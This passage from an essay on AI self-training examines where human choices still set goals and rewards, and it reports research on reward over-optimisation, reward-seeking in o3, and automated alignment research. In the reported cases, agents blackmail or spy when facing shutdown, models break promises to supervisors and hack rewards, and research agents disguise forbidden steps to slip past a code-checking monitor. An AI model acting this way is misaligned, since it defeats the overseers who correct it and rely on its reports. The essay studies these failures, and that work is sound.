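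Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results give no sign that judgement improves automatically as models become more capable, though the test had too few pairs to show that judgement is getting worse.

A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be a useful filter if its mistakes were random, but not if it consistently prefers, say, the more ambitious-sounding proposal. And if experts would agree with the labels only about three times in four, a perfect score would partly reflect the tastes of the people who wrote them.

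### A missing judge or a barrier in principle?

No amount of self-play can reveal which of several equally good conventions people use, such as which side of the road the British drive on. That information has to come from people, but they don't have to keep supplying it during training. Diplodocus used a fixed record of human games, which was enough to keep its play compatible with people's while it became much stronger. A language model starts with a far larger record of human language, and the results with GPT-3.5 suggest that this gives it some protection against drifting from human conventions, at least for a few rounds.

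No comparable argument shows that a model can't learn to judge an essay or a picture well. People learn this mostly from examples and other people's reactions, and a model can learn from the same material before self-training begins. The experiments so far have found bad judges: a reward model that favored Python, a rubric that missed false statements, and models that performed close to chance when judging research proposals. These failures are evidence only about those particular judges. Better judges would probably raise the level at which self-training stops helping, but they would also have to stay accurate when the model being trained produces outputs that exploit their weaknesses, which is harder than agreeing with people about ordinary essays.

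Art may be the hardest case because people value originality, which depends on what others have already made. The thousandth picture of a lighthouse in a storm is worse than the first, even if the two are identical. A judge of the model's work would need to know what else exists and what readers or viewers are tired of, and both change as new works appear, including the model's own.

The evidence therefore points more to a shortage of good judges than to a general barrier, except for conventions and changing tastes. A long run of self-training on writing could test this. Readers would rate samples from every round without knowing which round they came from, and their ratings would stay out of the training data. If their ratings levelled off while the judge's kept rising, the judge would be the problem, and a better one should restart the gains. If even judges that agreed closely with readers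 at the start failed after a few rounds, the problem would go beyond a shortage of good judges.

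## Goals and rewards that people still set

A better judge might restart progress in writing or art, but someone would still have to decide what counts as better. People make such decisions even for systems that developers describe as learning without people.

### Who decided what

Five such systems are worth auditing. Three are AlphaZero, Absolute Zero and Bailey and colleagues' self-play system for Lean. The fourth is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a chatbot on written principles (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the fifth, in which AI agents looked for ways to fix faults in other models.

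| Point of entry | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero | Self-play in Lean | Constitutional AI | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The rules of each game | Python, and three kinds of task | Lean's logic | 16 written principles | No copying from stronger models, no benchmark data, about 30 minutes of training per method |
| Tasks | The system's own games | The model's own programs, starting from one human example | 3,323 theorems from people, plus simpler ones that the model invents | Prompts from people and from a model | Ten faults that people chose |
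| Reward | Win, draw or loss | Python checks the answers, and a formula from the researchers rewards difficulty | Lean checks the proofs, and a model scores invented theorems on criteria people wrote | A model compares answers for harm, and people compare them for helpfulness | Scores on three to five benchmarks that people chose |
| Filter | None | Python rejects programs that fail or give inconsistent results | Keep correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves at most half the time | The model revises its own answers | A model checks each method against the rules, and ability tests reject harmful ones |
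| Stopping point | After 700,000 updates | The researchers' choice | After 200 rounds | The researchers' choice | 48 hours or a plateau |
| Final test | Matches against leading programs | Problems that people wrote | Share of the 3,323 theorems proved | People compare the chatbots' answers | A benchmark hidden from the agents, and an automated audit |

In every column, people wrote the rules, chose the final test, and decided when to stop or set the condition for stopping. The systems differ mostly in who supplies the tasks and the reward.

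The amount of human input is a poor measure of its importance. The rules of chess are short, but they determined the result of every chess game AlphaZero played. A model given a short list of sixteen principles has to interpret them each time it applies them, and it can misinterpret them.

The final test in the table is important because Absolute Zero's solver could have done well on its own proposer's tasks without learning anything useful. Only problems the proposer hadn't written could show that the solver's skills had carried over.

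### Constitutional AI

Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic paid people to compare a chatbot's answers and say which was less harmful. Bai and colleagues had a model make those comparisons instead. Their method uses supervised learning, followed by reinforcement learning.

1. Draft. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that tries to elicit something harmful.
2. Revise. The model receives one of the 16 principles at random, criticises its draft in light of it, and rewrites the draft. It does this several times.
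3. Fine-tune a model on the revised answers.
4. Compare. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the one that better fits a principle, again drawn at random.
5. Train a preference model, which predicts these choices and gives any answer a score.
6. Use that score as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The judge replaced the human labels for harm but not those for helpfulness, and people wrote about 42,500 of the roughly 183,000 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The judge also depended on human writing. It could apply a principle about choosing the less harmful answer only because it already had a good idea of what people mean by "harmful", which it got from its pretraining text.

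So people supplied the goals through a page of principles and the text the model had been trained on. Writing the principles takes much less work than collecting tens of thousands of comparisons, and anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is hard to do with a large set of labels. The researchers admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc. They also found that too much training produced a chatbot that scolded users or added stock reassurances that they were valued and cared for. The preference model gave these responses high scores, even though nobody wanted them.

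Written principles are still central to how Anthropic trains its models, although the methods have changed. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program in which a model trained first on generated memos, reports and blog posts explaining the principles, and then on examples of good behaviour. The researchers tested it in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it will be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7%. Principles with reasons worked better than rules alone, which the models tended to reinterpret to justify their actions. Almost all of the training text was synthetic, but every document elaborated on something that people had written.

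OpenAI researchers picked traits such as truthfulness and fairness and wrote them into realistic scenarios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. They added a small share of these scenarios to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health scenarios alone also reduced reward hacking, so people may not need to specify good behaviour separately for every field, though the researchers still chose the traits.

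A model that scores answers against a long list of principles may not apply each one as intended. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a rule on its own and then within a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the rule within OpenAI's full published guidelines.

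Nearly all the inconsistencies were towards leniency, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Training judges for consistency and rewriting the rules more clearly helped, but asking judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Drawing one principle at a time, as Bai and colleagues did, avoids the problem during scoring. But Liao and colleagues suspect that rewarding models rule by rule is partly why models handle whole sets of rules badly.

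### Why a fixed reward fails under pressure

The stock reassurances are an example of over-optimisation, in which a model's proxy reward keeps rising after the quality of its output has started to fall.

Some loss is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in quality, with error making up the other 2. Quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does.

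Quality falls when the reward model makes larger errors on the answers the model is being trained towards. This happens when those answers are unlike the ones the reward model learned from.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then trained a language model on a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

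They described how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. At first, the α term dominates and quality rises. The β term grows with distance and eventually outweighs it. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration gives these values.

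| Distance from the start, d | Change in true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.07 |
| 16 | −1.74 |

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here. The curve returns to zero at e^(α/β), about 12.2. The second distance is always e (about 2.7) times the first, whatever the constants. The proxy score keeps rising between these two points, so it doesn't show the decline.

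With larger proxies, the model improved more before its gold score peaked. Larger language models started better and gained less from training, but they over-optimised by a similar amount. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not raise its gold score at a given distance from that point, so in these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

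These results are from 2022, and the gold standard was itself a model. The same pattern has since appeared in quite different set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of such training, did not remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with rubric rewards reached its highest true score on a different set of health questions, 31.2%, at about update 240. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%, but by update 600 the model was worse than at update 240.

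A stronger judge can expose some of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of three leading models from different companies. All the judges use the same rubric, so the comparison can reveal when the training judge misapplies it, but not when the rubric itself omits something important.

More human data also helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the distance at which quality peaks must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy, and asks how far a developer should let a model move for a given number of comparisons. A developer can also collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, which corrects the proxy for the kinds of answers the model now gives. Both remedies need people because, as Schaul observed, reinforcement learning can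 correct behaviour but not the reward. Every update in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked as intended, and no number of further updates would have repaired the proxy.

### When a model learns to pursue the score

A model can over-optimise a reward by repeating what has scored well, even if it has no representation of the reward. A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to predict what its grader will reward and to do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model looks the same as a well-behaved one.

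To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They used several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. For instance, the grader likes one way of building a list in Python and users like another.
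2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each does what its grader supposedly likes.

The documents include a second authority because early attempts described only one authority's preference, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that changed its code might then have been trying to please the user.

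Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

The researchers then tested a choice with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the job then turned out to require it.

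| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Learning that honesty would be rewarded did change its behaviour, which suggests that its good conduct in the last column depended on its beliefs about the grader.

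*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, also checks the method on models with known aims. The researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for each model. A model that others had trained to cheat on tests scored 86 points on the measure, compared with 33 for the original model.

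The o3 result comes from one company's training run, so it may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it is better evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking than that o3 was unusual.

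Such learned habits may also be limited to graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks it could find. The model cheated freely on tests but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless researchers told it in the prompt that the conversation would be graded and made the grader visible.

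Why would training favour attention to the grader? A simple calculation shows how any trait can spread without a reward of its own. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5, because the flattering answers also happen to be more thorough. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, then

change in share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward = 0.016 / 0.52 ≈ 0.03.

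Flattery rises from 20% to 23% in one round, and to 61% after ten if the rewards stay the same. This calculation uses a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, the equation very closely tracked the rise and fall of an unrewarded trait. A trait that never appeared in an output could not spread, however useful it would have been.

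*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework of this kind. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures that cause it, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one of a hundred environments gets practised 1% of the time, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

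If the prediction is right, training on varied problems involves a trade-off. The variety plausibly helped ProRL's training stay stable for so long, but it may also make a model more likely to learn about graders in general.

### Could a system choose its own goals?

If fixed rewards fail, one response is to let the system decide what to pursue. Researchers have tried this for decades with novelty rewards, which an agent receives for reaching situations it has not seen before. Such an agent can watch television static forever, because every frame is new.

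Rewarding learning progress, as Cowsik and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but many of the things an agent can learn are pointless. An agent could make steady progress by learning to stack three blocks, then four, then five, without doing anything a person would care about.

In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on human text to pick new tasks that seemed interesting and worthwhile, given what an agent could already do. A measure of learning progress kept the difficulty suitable. They tested this in a simplified game similar to Minecraft, to which they added many repetitive tasks and many impossible ones. Agents trained with both signals learned more of the interesting tasks than agents trained with learning progress alone. The researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, so the language model's success depended on its choices matching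 theirs.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that makes the role of the observer explicit. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's error in predicting a system's T-th product after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are

- novel, so that for any fixed t, the error keeps growing for products further in the future; and
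- learnable, so that for any fixed T, the error shrinks as the observer studies more of what came before.

A program that prints the same poem every day fails the first condition, and static fails the second. AlphaGo meets both for a human player, who finds its later games harder to predict but can learn from studying them. Under this definition, the observer chooses how to measure error, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. For example, AlphaGo's games would not be interesting to an observer who cared only about the colour of the pieces.

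Silver and Sutton propose a more practical reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They suggest that a neural network could combine measurable signals, such as exam results, energy use and heart rate, into a reward under the user's guidance. A person might state the goal of getting fitter, and the network would select heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the person then reported feeling worse, the network would change the combination. A small amount of human feedback would thus direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

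This directly addresses the problem of a fixed proxy by letting the proxy change. It also keeps the loop open for as long as the user keeps responding. But the user's satisfaction is also a proxy, and encouraging messages might raise it more easily than exercise does.

One objection to all these proposals is that the system hasn't really chosen its goals. People chose to reward learning progress and chose the language model used to determine what is interesting, and the user asked to get fitter.

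People do set the initial reward, but making one choice at the start is very different from giving continuing feedback. After such a choice, AlphaZero developed a style of chess that none of its designers could have described. People didn't choose the drives that evolution gave them either, yet few would conclude that they never choose their own goals. A system with a broad initial reward could set itself many particular goals that its designers had not thought of.

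If people choose a system's goal or reward only once, at the start, the system cannot correct a mistake in that choice. If rewarding an agent for learning progress leads it to build ever taller stacks of blocks, nothing in the reward marks this as a failure. This hardly matters in Go, because the initial choice was right. For broader aims, there is little reason to expect anyone to choose correctly the first time, and this is a stronger reason for continuing human input than any limit on what a system can learn.

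### AI systems that do AI research

In AI research, models now make many decisions that people used to make. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, built the data, trained the model and shared their results on a forum.

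The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so 74% of the methods they invented were self-training, which used text that the faulty model had generated itself. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that they had never seen.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, which could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. In a fairer test, some agents started from a human idea, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

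The agents chose the direction, the method and the data, while people chose the faults, the benchmarks, the limits on computing time and the rules. The choice of benchmarks mattered because agents that optimised only one of them found methods that did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden step to get it past the model that checked their code.

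Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a narrower skill, choosing which experiment to run next. People set eight research problems and decided how to score each one. A model or a human expert then proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

They then hid the score on four of the problems, which is closer to ordinary research, where researchers aren't given a reliable measure of progress. The efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half, although with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. Both models built their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests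 often predicted the real score poorly. A model can therefore supply its own measure of success to some extent, and newer models may be better at it.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing time more than a lack of originality in models. The experts were better than the models at recognising when an improvement was only noise.

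*TasteVal* does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving. On the related task of picking the better of two safety proposals, the newest models did no better than chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this could be dangerous in safety research, where much of the work has no benchmark and the results are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could convince people that a new model is safe with an argument whose errors neither they nor anyone else has noticed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents avoided this problem because people had already turned each fault into something a computer could measure.
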